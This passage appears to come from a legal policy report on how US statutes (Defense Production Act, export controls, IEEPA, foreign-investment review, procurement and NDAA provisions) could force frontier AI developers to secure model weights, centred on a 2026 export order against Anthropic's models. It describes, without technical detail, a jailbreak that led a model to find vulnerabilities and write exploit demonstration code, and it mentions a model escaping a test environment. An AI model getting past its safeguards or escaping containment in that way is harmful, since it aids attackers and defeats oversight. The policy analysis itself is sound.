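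No court ruled on any of this. The Pentagon did not invoke the Act, according to Axios' *Dems tee up legislative response to Pentagon AI fight* (2026), and instead moved to blacklist Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. If it had issued an order, Anthropic would most likely have complied under protest and asked a court for an emergency halt, because refusal carries criminal penalties. Baker has observed that a power the government might have can give it enough leverage without being invoked. The threat alone did not persuade Anthropic, though other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work.

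### Section 708 and a shared security standard

Section 708 gives companies that act under an approved voluntary agreement a defense against civil and criminal antitrust suits. The President must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defense or preparedness, and can then consult companies about an agreement. Before the agreement takes effect, the Attorney General must find that its purpose could not reasonably be achieved in a way that restricts competition less.

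Trump used the language of that first finding in a June 11, 2026 memorandum on munitions, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. A similar finding about the theft of AI models could open talks on a shared security standard.

Such a standard might require each member to reach RAND's SL3 by a set date and to admit auditors the members had jointly approved. Members might also exchange details of attempted thefts. They could agree not to place weights with any cloud provider that fell below the standard, or to delay training a more capable model until its data centre met a higher one. Antitrust protection would matter most for those last two terms, which could otherwise look like rivals boycotting a supplier or agreeing to limit output. Bullock and colleagues suggest that fear of antitrust enforcement has prevented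 such cooperation between AI developers, and that section 708 could support a voluntary form of licensing.

Section 708 would suit the signers of the White House Accord, who have already agreed to meet and develop common standards. But joining an agreement under it is voluntary, and a developer with poor security would have the most work to do and so the most reason to stay out.

The government could also pay for better security. Title III of the Act authorises loans, purchases and subsidies for industrial capacity needed for national defense, and agencies can attach conditions to the money. A heavily protected data centre for frontier models might qualify. Developers could avoid the conditions by declining the money.

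### What the Act could do to the example developer

The Act reaches the example developer more easily than contract law does, even though the developer sells nothing to the government.

| Power | Does it bind the developer? | What can the government demand? | How can it check? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 705 | Yes | Information about its security | Reports, subpoenas and inspections | Criminal fine of up to $10,000 |
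| Title I priorities | Yes, if the government places a rated order | First place for that order, perhaps with security terms for the copy that serves it | Whatever the order provides | Criminal fine of up to $10,000 |
| Title I allocations | Possibly, when it needs scarce chips | Perhaps secure weights as a condition of supply, which no court has tested | The government would have to write rules | Loss of the supply, and the same criminal fine for breaking an order |
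| Section 708 | Only if it joins | Whatever the members agree | Whatever the agreement provides | None for staying out |

None of the four provisions clearly lets an official order this developer to secure its weights. The strongest approach would combine two of them. The Commerce Department would use section 705 to find out how the developer guarded its weights, then withhold new chips under Title I until the developer improved its security. Each step has some basis in the text, but together they would amount to a licensing system that Congress never described. The developer could also keep running its existing models while it challenged the system in court.

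### Expiry and reauthorisation

Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them. The last long authorisation ended in September 2025, and the powers lapsed until November. Congress then extended them to January 30, 2026, and later to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

The latest extension, part of a stopgap funding law, moved the Act's expiry to December 11, 2026 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, dated August 2, 2026). The Senate passed the funding measure 90–6 on August 8 and the House approved it 370–48 on September 1 (GovConWire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*). Trump signed it the next day. In October, the administration turned to the Act's funding to raise fuel production (CBS News, *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S.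 gas*). The Act was therefore in force in early December 2026, days before it was due to expire.

A lapse would end the government's power to demand information under section 705 and to issue new orders under Title I. Work under existing rated contracts could continue. The law firm Haynes Boone says agencies could arguably also place new rated orders under some contracts awarded before the lapse. Section 708 has no expiry date, so the government would keep its power to approve voluntary agreements. A long lapse would be unusual, since Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times since 1950.

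The main reauthorisation bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act to September 30, 2031, and make the powers in this section harder to use on AI developers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) deletes "or appropriate" from section 705 and Title I, so officials would have to show that a demand was necessary. The President could use Title I only in a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. That limit may be weaker than it sounds, since the President declares national emergencies. The bill would raise the maximum fines tenfold, to $100,000.

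The bill sets no security standard for AI. It would create a subcommittee on emerging technology within the Act's interagency committee, with AI as one of six fields to consider. The subcommittee would study how these technologies affect national defense and how industry and agencies could use them. After the Anthropic dispute, Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, planned an amendment that would bar agencies from retaliating against AI vendors but would not impose security requirements on them.

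The dispute also threatened support for the Act. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee responsible for it, and Senator Andy Kim warned in a statement that using the Act against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism*, 2026). Bipartisan support still held in the House committee in April, when it approved H.R. 7688 by 41 votes to none. Nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate by mid-August.

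## Export controls and powers over foreign transactions

Unlike most of the Defense Production Act, export law is permanent. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security does this through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The June 2026 order against Anthropic was the government's first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and lawyers disagree about whether Commerce had the power to issue it.

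### How the regulations work

The EAR apply to "items", which can be physical goods, software or technology. Technology here means information needed to develop, produce or use another item, such as the design of a radar component. The regulations cover nearly everything in the United States, and American-made items anywhere, but most items need no licence. The bureau can require one in two main ways. It can put a type of item on its control list and specify the destinations for which exporters need a licence. It can also require a licence for any covered item when the likely user or use is dangerous, such as when a foreign military intelligence service might obtain it.

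Published information and software generally fall outside the EAR. Information counts as published if it is publicly available without restrictions on passing it on, according to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*. The EAR therefore usually stop applying to model weights once the developer posts them online for anyone to download.

Exporting an item means sending or taking it out of the United States, whether by ship or by email. The regulations also cover reexports, from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country.

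Revealing technology or source code (the instructions a programmer writes) to another person is a "release", which can also count as an export. A release to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. If a Canadian engineer in a company's California laboratory reads a controlled design, the company has exported the design to Canada. U.S. citizens and lawful permanent residents don't count as foreign persons.

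In a 2016 rule, the bureau explained that briefly seeing an item does not necessarily count as a release and that potential access does not count as one, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs.

The bureau usually imposes a new licence requirement by publishing a rule. It can act faster with an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence from that moment, as it did with Nvidia in 2022. The bureau doesn't publish these letters. Commerce has sent them fairly regularly to chip companies, often before issuing broader public restrictions, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

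The bureau can attach conditions to a licence, including security requirements. A wilful violation can bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison, which is far heavier than the Defense Production Act's $10,000 fine.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, Commerce issued the AI Diffusion Rule, the first export rule to cover model weights. It added the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations to the control list, unless their developers had published the weights. The proposed reporting rule under the Defense Production Act used the same threshold.

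The rule used access to foreign markets to encourage better security. Companies with headquarters in the United States or certain allied countries could send weights to many destinations without individual licences, but only if they stored the weights securely. Data centre operators that wanted large numbers of advanced chips could apply for a general authorisation, which required them to meet conditions on cybersecurity, physical security, staff and suppliers.

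These conditions were closer to a binding security standard for frontier weights than anything else the federal government had issued. But they applied mainly to weights and chips going abroad, so the example developer, which keeps its weights on its own servers in the United States, could have ignored most of them.

Few of the conditions applied. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. The department said the rule "would have stifled American innovation". A year later, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) still described the control-list entry for weights as unenforced, while the Harvard essay treats the whole rule as rescinded. Either way, Commerce had no working rule for model weights when it became alarmed about Anthropic's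 models.

### The June 2026 letters

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Anthropic made Fable 5 public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards, and their report reached the government.

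Accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic had. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had tried and failed to persuade the company to pause the models. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw its newest model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. Both accounts could be true. Amodei had several calls with senior officials before the order, but officials may have discussed the bypass without presenting it as a national security threat.

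At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence to export, reexport or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text in News Times (2026). The letter covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including the Americans whom the letter did not affect. Its other models stayed online.

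Lutnick wrote in a letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the Anthropic models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not explain in the letter how such users would use them. Officials also worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations.

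The restrictions ended in two stages. On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to more than 100 American companies and government agencies, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed under the order. On June 30, Lutnick wrote that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

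### The dispute over the jailbreak

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do something its safeguards should block. The two sides agreed that Amazon had found one but disagreed about how serious it was.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, defended the export order as a reluctant last resort. He said a credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that the bypass could make a cyber weapon usable. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused, putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

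Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow. In the Amazon report, Fable had identified software vulnerabilities and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model Anthropic tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic also said that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak, which would unblock a wide range of harmful behaviour.

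Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the examples in Amazon's report gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and they can't show how much more a skilled attacker could have got from the same bypass. The government has not published any tests of its own. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the bureau, told a House committee that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks", not on a phone call. When members asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). Officials had judged Anthropic's safeguards inadequate, but the company says that the government's own testers at CAISI examined its safeguards from both before and after the order and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

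More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The order had also ended access to the models for people who used them to find and fix flaws.

### How the licence requirement became leverage

Because Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans, the June 12 letter kept it from selling Fable to anyone until Commerce granted a licence or changed the order. The letter did not order Anthropic to fix anything, but the restriction gave officials strong leverage to negotiate over the model's safeguards.

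Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, to catch the behaviour in Amazon's report. It says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The company made several promises to the government as well:

- to give officials expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release
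- to investigate significant jailbreaks quickly and notify the government
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research
- to work on a shared, voluntary security and evaluation standard for frontier developers.

Lutnick cited these talks when he eased the order. His June 26 letter referred to "significant progress" and to Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. He lifted the remaining controls after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Some of the promises extended work Anthropic was already doing with the government, so the order did not produce all of them.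 The new classifier is clearer evidence of the government's leverage, because Anthropic built it to address a bypass it considered minor.

The government therefore had a penalty and a way to check the result, but still no published standard. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to restore access and whether other developers' models had the same abilities. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, lists their twelve questions. The settlement's known terms concerned misuse of the models and set no standard for protecting Anthropic's weights from theft.

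Kessler suggested the bureau could use the same leverage on other developers. Asked how the government could get the next developer to cooperate with the review framework under Executive Order 14409, he said companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A developer could reasonably take that as a warning to join the framework.

### Were the legal grounds strong enough?

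Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of the 2018 act, authorises interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

The second provision fits part of the order. Mythos's reported hacking abilities gave the bureau some factual basis for worrying about foreign spy agencies, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). But the law firm found no precedent for using that concern to restrict every foreign person, a category that includes a Danish hospital as well as a Russian intelligence service.

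On the first provision, the House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process they believe the law requires before the department can identify an emerging technology. Kessler later said that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. He was describing the bureau's general practice with is-informed letters, so his statement does not settle whether the emerging-technology provision has its own requirements.

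The regulations also have to apply to what a chatbot company provides. The government could try to control the model's weights, its individual answers or access to it over the internet, and the government's legal case differs for each.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls model weights "the cleanest fit" for export controls. They are the technology itself, and the Harvard essay agrees that giving someone access to them is probably a release. But chatbot customers never receive the weights, which stay on the developer's servers, so controlling the weights would mainly affect foreign employees who work with them directly. Rozenshtein warns that this could shut out researchers needed to fix the safety problem and, over time, make it hard for American developers to hire foreign talent.

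The bureau could still use export controls on model weights to improve security, by requiring developers to have a technology control plan before they let foreign employees work with the weights. Companies and universities that handle controlled technology already use these plans, which include staff screening, logs of who uses a system, physical security and regular audits. Just Security recommends them for AI developers. A developer could avoid the requirement by giving access only to citizens and permanent residents, even if its security was otherwise poor. A developer whose weights are stolen also has not ordinarily exported them, so the law does not clearly punish it for leaving them unprotected.

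Suppose a user abroad asks a chatbot for help with a missile guidance system and gets usable technical instructions. Just Security argues that export law clearly covers such an answer, because the definition of controlled technology depends on what the information is for, not on whether a person or a machine wrote it. The developer would probably be the exporter, since it controls who can use the model. Civil liability doesn't require fault, so a developer could be liable even if the user tricked the model.

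The Law Reform Institute worked with an expert on the State Department's arms export rules, which are separate from the EAR, to test whether models from four leading American developers could produce controlled information. Every model answered straightforward questions with information that those rules would probably control, in at least one weapons category. The testers did not build anything to check whether the answers were accurate, so the results show that the legal problem exists but not how much the models helped.

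Rozenshtein thinks the EAR's definition of technology arguably covers such answers too. The Harvard essay objects that the June 12 order was not written that way, because it restricted two whole models without identifying the controlled items that their answers might help someone build. The answers also did not exist yet, so the government would be treating potential access to information as a release, contrary to the bureau's 2016 rule.

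Many answers would also fall outside export controls because they repeat published information. Just Security argues, however, that a model can combine scattered facts into something nobody has published, and that an answer to one user is not publication. That seems right, but it makes compliance very difficult. Experts can spend hours deciding whether one document is controlled, and the result may depend on the reader's nationality, which a chatbot usually can't verify.

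A control on answers could include a condition about filters, which developers already use. Rozenshtein points out that a complete ban on foreign access would then depend on whether the existing filters work. The dispute over Amazon's bypass therefore matters legally as well as technically. If Fable's filters reliably stopped dangerous answers, the government had less reason to block all the other answers.

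**Access over the internet.** The government's case is weakest here, yet the June 12 order could take Fable away from ordinary users only if online access counts as an export. Commerce's past guidance suggests otherwise. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau took a narrow view of when cloud services involve exports. In 2014, it wrote that letting customers use software in the cloud without downloading it does not export the software (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, 2026). Fable users were in much the same position, since they sent questions and received answers but never saw the model's weights or source code.

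The Harvard essay expects Commerce to respond with an argument about distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a massive number of questions. Anthropic has warned that Chinese developers copy its models' abilities this way. If access to a model lets a rival reproduce part of its technology, the government could argue that providing access releases that technology.

The essay rejects that argument by comparing chatbots to object code. The regulations exclude object code from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from a compiled program. It is hard to see why the possibility of reconstruction should create a release for a chatbot when it does not for a compiled program. Distillation also takes a massive number of questions, but the order barred a foreign user from asking even one.

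Commerce has better arguments outside the wording of "release". The old opinions dealt with particular facts, as Latham & Watkins notes, and none involved a service that could find flaws in other people's software. Courts also tend to uphold export decisions, according to Cremean (2026), and Congress exempted most of the 2018 act from the ordinary procedures for challenging agency action. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* calls the government's case persuasive because a fast suspension stops a possible deemed export while officials examine the technical merits. That is a good reason to act quickly under an existing power, but it does little to show that remote access is an export.

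Anthropic might also have argued that Fable was published software, which the Harvard essay describes as a plausible argument. But the public could use Fable without being able to copy or share the software, so the argument seems weaker for Fable than for a downloadable model.

Commerce could give a future order a stronger legal basis. Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau publish a control in its category for new technologies, specifying the technical features that bring a model under the control. Developers would then know which models were covered, but the bureau would still have to show that remote access counts as an export, unless Congress changed the law.

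### Legion's lawsuit

On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company with developers in Canada and a platform built on Fable 5, sued the government in federal court in Washington. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the filing the next day. In *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, the company asked the court to cancel the June 12 order and block its enforcement. It argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act and emergency powers law, and that the model and its answers were "informational materials", which that law protects.

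The government withdrew the order a week later, and there is no reported ruling in the case. The government could ask the court to dismiss the suit as moot because Legion can use Fable again. Legion could reply that a defendant usually can't end a case by stopping the conduct while remaining free to resume it. Lutnick's June 26 letter partly supports that reply, because he reserved the right to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed. But his June 30 announcement withdrew the controls entirely, which helps the government. If the court dismisses the case as moot, Commerce could use the same theory again without any court having ruled on it.

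### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress was already considering a bill to cover remote access before the June letters. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. Its sponsors were mainly concerned about Chinese companies using foreign data centres to rent advanced chips that they could not legally buy. An earlier version had stalled in the Senate after passing the House in 2024.

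The bill would let Commerce require a licence when a foreign person uses a controlled item remotely over a network, if the Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Because the bill is not limited to chips, it could cover a foreign customer's use of a chatbot if the model counts as an item under the EAR. Commerce would still have to write rules on which items and users need a licence.

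The debate on the bill weakens the government's defence of the June order. Representative Mike Lawler, its sponsor, told the House that existing controls "do not apply to remote access of items", according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Representative Gabe Amo, who led the debate for the Democrats, said more cautiously that current law does not "explicitly" cover remote access. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both treat the bill as a sign that Commerce lacked this power. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass bills to clarify a power that an agency already has, and statements made in 2026 don't establish what Congress meant in 2018.

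The bill might also do more for weight security than its sponsors intended. It defines remote access to include access on a "reckless, or negligent basis", so Commerce could argue that a developer negligently provided remote access if foreign hackers reached its weights through an obvious security flaw. Developers would then have something close to a duty to protect their weights, enforced by export penalties. But the wording is ambiguous, and nobody in the House debate suggested this use. Without a clearer provision or a published rule, developers would not know how much security was enough.

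The Senate version went to the Banking Committee, where it was still awaiting action in March 2026. On June 25, FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) urged Congress to pass the bill, nearly two weeks after Commerce had acted as if it already had the power the bill would grant.

### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the basis for most U.S. sanctions. It lets the President restrict transactions in which foreigners have an interest, after declaring a national emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad. The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control enforces the sanctions and can issue licences with conditions.

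IEEPA deals with online services more directly than the EAR does. Sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services, so the Treasury would not have to argue that a chatbot "releases" technology. The Treasury might license a developer to serve customers in a sanctioned country only if the developer verified their identities, kept records and blocked certain uses. But the conditions would apply to foreign business, and a developer could avoid them by leaving that country's market.

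The statute also has an exception for informational materials, which Congress added to protect the exchange of ideas across borders. The Harvard essay concludes that this exception arguably covers Fable and its answers, and that IEEPA would have been an even weaker basis for the June order than export law. The Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. A general duty to protect model weights would be even harder to justify for a developer that stores them in the United States, because the government would have to connect the developer's domestic security practices to a foreign interest or transaction.

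### Identifying cloud customers

In January 2024, Commerce proposed a rule under IEEPA that would require American companies that rent out computing power to identify their foreign customers, and to make their foreign resellers identify theirs. The American companies would also have to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with malicious hacking. Commerce could restrict or ban accounts that it found foreign hackers were using.

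Identity checks would help the government find a foreign group that rented American chips to train a dangerous model or run stolen weights. They could also make narrower restrictions practical. Anthropic shut down Fable for everyone because it could not tell which users were foreign. With reliable identity records, it might have kept serving its American customers.

The proposal would not have given Anthropic those records, because it covers customers who rent computers to run their own software, not people who use a finished chatbot. It also sets no standard for how an American developer protects its weights. Trump's repeal of Executive Order 14110 weakened the proposal's AI reporting duty, which that order had requested, but the customer identification part also rests on an earlier order from January 2021.

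### Foreign technology in American systems

Another set of rules lets Commerce ban or restrict technology from companies connected to foreign adversaries, such as China and Russia. These rules come from Executive Order 13873, which Trump issued in 2019 under IEEPA. In 2024, Commerce used them to ban Kaspersky, a Russian company, from selling its antivirus software to American customers.

The department could use its powers over foreign transactions to keep Chinese networking equipment or management software out of data centres that hold frontier model weights. It could also let a company keep some equipment on the condition that the company isolates it from sensitive systems or lets outside experts inspect it. Either condition would make it harder for a foreign government to reach the weights through a supplier.

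The power depends on a connection with a foreign adversary, so it would not stop a developer that bought only American equipment from leaving the weights on a poorly protected server. It also does not fit a case like Fable's. The Harvard essay notes that the 2019 order was aimed at technology entering the country, whereas the June letters concerned an American product leaving it. Commerce has also been slow to use these rules in some areas. In July 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga asked Kessler why the bureau had not acted on a request that four committee chairmen had made nine months earlier to address risks in sectors such as chipmaking equipment and undersea cables.

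### Foreign-investment review

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments for national security risks. Congress put this power in the Defense Production Act but exempted it from the Act's expiry date. The committee can review a foreign takeover of any American business. It can also review some smaller investments in companies with sensitive technology, if the investor gets a board seat, access to technical secrets or a role in important decisions.

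Review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States may be the best of the foreign-transaction powers for protecting model weights. The committee can approve an investment on the condition that the company sign a security agreement. The agreement might bar the investor's staff from accessing the weights and require a government-approved security officer and outside auditors. The committee can monitor compliance and fine a company that breaks the agreement. It can also tailor the terms to one developer's systems, which is difficult to do in a general rule.

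A developer with no foreign investors would never face such a review, and one with foreign investors can often avoid it by selling them only passive stakes. Any security measures the committee demands must also address the risk from the investment. If an investor from a friendly country wanted a board seat, the committee could demand protection against that investor, but it would struggle to justify demanding a complete defence against Chinese hackers unconnected to the deal.

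Technology on the export control list can count as "critical technology", which brings more foreign investments under the committee's review. If Commerce put model weights back on the list and enforced the entry, the committee would also have more leverage over frontier developers.

### Section 606(c) of the Communications Act

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 gives the President emergency control over radio stations and some other devices. The President must first proclaim that there is a war, a threat of war, a public peril or disaster, or another national emergency. The government can then close the stations or take over their equipment, and must pay the owners for its use.

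The section's wording makes it difficult to apply to data centres. For devices other than radio stations, it covers only those suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles. A very broad reading could still let the President shut down a data centre or put it under federal control, because it is full of devices that emit electromagnetic radiation. An agency in control could then isolate the servers or limit who could use them. A separate provision covers wire communications, but only during war or a threat of war.

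Even if a court accepted the broad reading, section 606(c) would be a poor way to secure AI systems. It would let the President close a data centre or take it over, but not set a security standard for a company that keeps running its own servers.

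## Conditions on government contracts and government systems

The federal government can put a security standard in a contract even if no agency could impose that standard by rule, because a rule requires statutory authority and a contract requires only the company's agreement. In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court compared the government to a private business that can choose its suppliers and set its terms. Procurement laws require competition and fair treatment of bidders, but an agency that asks every bidder for the same level of security should have little difficulty complying.

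### The President's power over purchasing

A President who wants the same terms in every agency's contracts usually relies on the 1949 Procurement Act, which lets the President set policies for an "economical and efficient" purchasing system. Courts ask whether a policy has a "reasonably close nexus", or link, to those two goals.

Courts can apply that test generously. In 1979, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld an order by President Carter that denied large contracts to companies that ignored voluntary limits on wage and price rises. The court accepted that the order would probably keep the government's own costs down. In 2021, President Biden used the Act to require COVID-19 vaccination for contractors' staff, but several appeals courts blocked enforcement in states that had sued. If making workers healthier were enough to connect a rule to efficient purchasing,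 the President could use the Act to regulate almost anything about a contractor's staff.

A security clause for the AI products that agencies use would probably be upheld, because a compromised product can expose government data and cost a lot to replace. A clause covering every copy of a model's weights is less directly related to the purchase, but the government could still defend it because someone who stole any copy could search it in private for ways around the model's safeguards, then use them against the copy that serves the government. A clause about models the government never buys would be more like the vaccine requirement.

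Most agencies take their contract clauses from the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a shared rulebook, and the Pentagon adds its own supplement. One standard clause requires contractors to apply 15 basic safeguards, such as limiting access to authorised users, to their systems that hold non-public government information. The main contractor must include (or "flow down") the same clause in its subcontracts. The government usually has no contract with the subcontractor, so it enforces the clause through the main contractor.

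This flow-down requirement exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, which are sold to the government in the same form as to everyone else. A standard AI product might qualify, so a clause meant to cover AI suppliers would have to address the exemption explicitly.

An agency can withhold payment or end the contract if a company breaks a security clause. A company that lies about its compliance also risks a suit under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses plus penalties. In 2025, the gene-sequencing company Illumina paid $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold agencies machines with security weaknesses.

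### Security rules for federal systems

An AI product has to meet several sets of rules before agencies can use it for sensitive work. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) makes each agency responsible for its information and systems, including those that contractors run for it. The FedRAMP program lets agencies share one security review of a cloud service. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program checks defense contractors' cybersecurity. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issues binding operational directives, which require civilian agencies to deal with particular threats.

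| Rules | Whom they bind | What they demand | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISMA | Agencies | Protection that matches the risk | Agency officials and inspectors general |
| FedRAMP | Cloud services that want federal customers | Security controls for low, moderate or high risk | Usually an outside assessor, then federal officials |
| CMMC | Defense contractors that handle non-public government information | Between 15 and 134 requirements, depending on the level | The contractor, an outside assessor or the Pentagon, depending on the level |
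| Binding operational directives | Civilian agencies | Specific action, usually by a deadline | CISA |

Under these rules, a company that wants to sell to the government may have to pass a demanding review. In June 2025, the General Services Administration and the Pentagon authorised Anthropic's Claude at FedRAMP's High level and the Pentagon's Impact Levels 4 and 5. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these as the highest levels of cloud security certification for unclassified work. Anthropic also obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

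But the rules mainly protect the government's information, and they may not cover most copies of a model's weights. FedRAMP reviews a service within a defined boundary. If a developer trains its models in one data centre and serves agencies from another, the review can cover only the second, even if both hold the same weights.

CMMC has a similar gap. It applies to systems that handle information the government supplies or that a contractor creates for the government. The weights of a commercial model that a developer trained with its own money would not ordinarily be such information. The Pentagon began putting CMMC into contracts in November 2025 and scheduled the phase in which many contracts would require an outside assessment to start in November 2026.

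CISA's directives can force quick action, but only by federal agencies. In 2017, its parent department, the Department of Homeland Security, ordered civilian agencies to find and remove Kaspersky's software. Kaspersky could still sell to other US customers until the Commerce Department banned those sales in 2024. An agency could pass on a directive's requirements through its contract with an AI developer, but CISA could not order the developer to fix its servers.

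### AI security in the defense act for fiscal 2026

Congress addressed part of the gap around model weights in the annual defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026. President Trump signed the act on December 18, 2025 (Crowell & Moring, *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2025). Section 1512 covers how the Pentagon protects its AI, and section 1513 what it requires from suppliers.

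Section 1512 gave the Pentagon 180 days, until June 16, 2026, to adopt a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity and governance. The policy must cover industry standards, staff training and security throughout a system's life, according to GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* The section also required a report on threats and defences by August 31, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*.

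Section 1513 directs the Pentagon to develop a framework of "cybersecurity and physical security standards and best practices" for the AI it acquires (quoted in Nextgov, *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters*, 2025). The framework covers companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI under an agreement with the Pentagon. Its definition of AI technology includes a model's weights, source code and training data, so it can protect the model itself as well as the government's information. Ferraro's *CMMC for AI* calls the framework "an important first".

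AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* lists counterfeit parts, data poisoning (corrupting the material a model learns from), jailbreaks and unauthorised access among the threats the Pentagon's policy must address. Section 1513 also covers insider threats, tampering and the theft of AI systems. The two sections therefore deal with the first two security jobs, protecting weights and making deployed systems resist attack. They apply less clearly to a model that breaks out of a test environment on its own.

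Section 1513 leaves the level of security to the Pentagon, which must set requirements that vary with risk and weigh their costs against their benefits, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*. The Pentagon is to build on existing standards, including CMMC, and put the requirements into contracts through its acquisition rules. AGORA correctly classifies the statute as applying primarily to the government, since a supplier has no duty under the framework until its contract contains one.

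The Pentagon's choice of which copies of a model to cover could matter more than its choice of controls. The definition is broad enough to support a clause protecting an acquired model's weights wherever the developer keeps them, but a narrower clause might cover only the copy that runs for the Pentagon. Congress could settle such points itself in the annual defense authorisation act.

### The June 2026 memorandum

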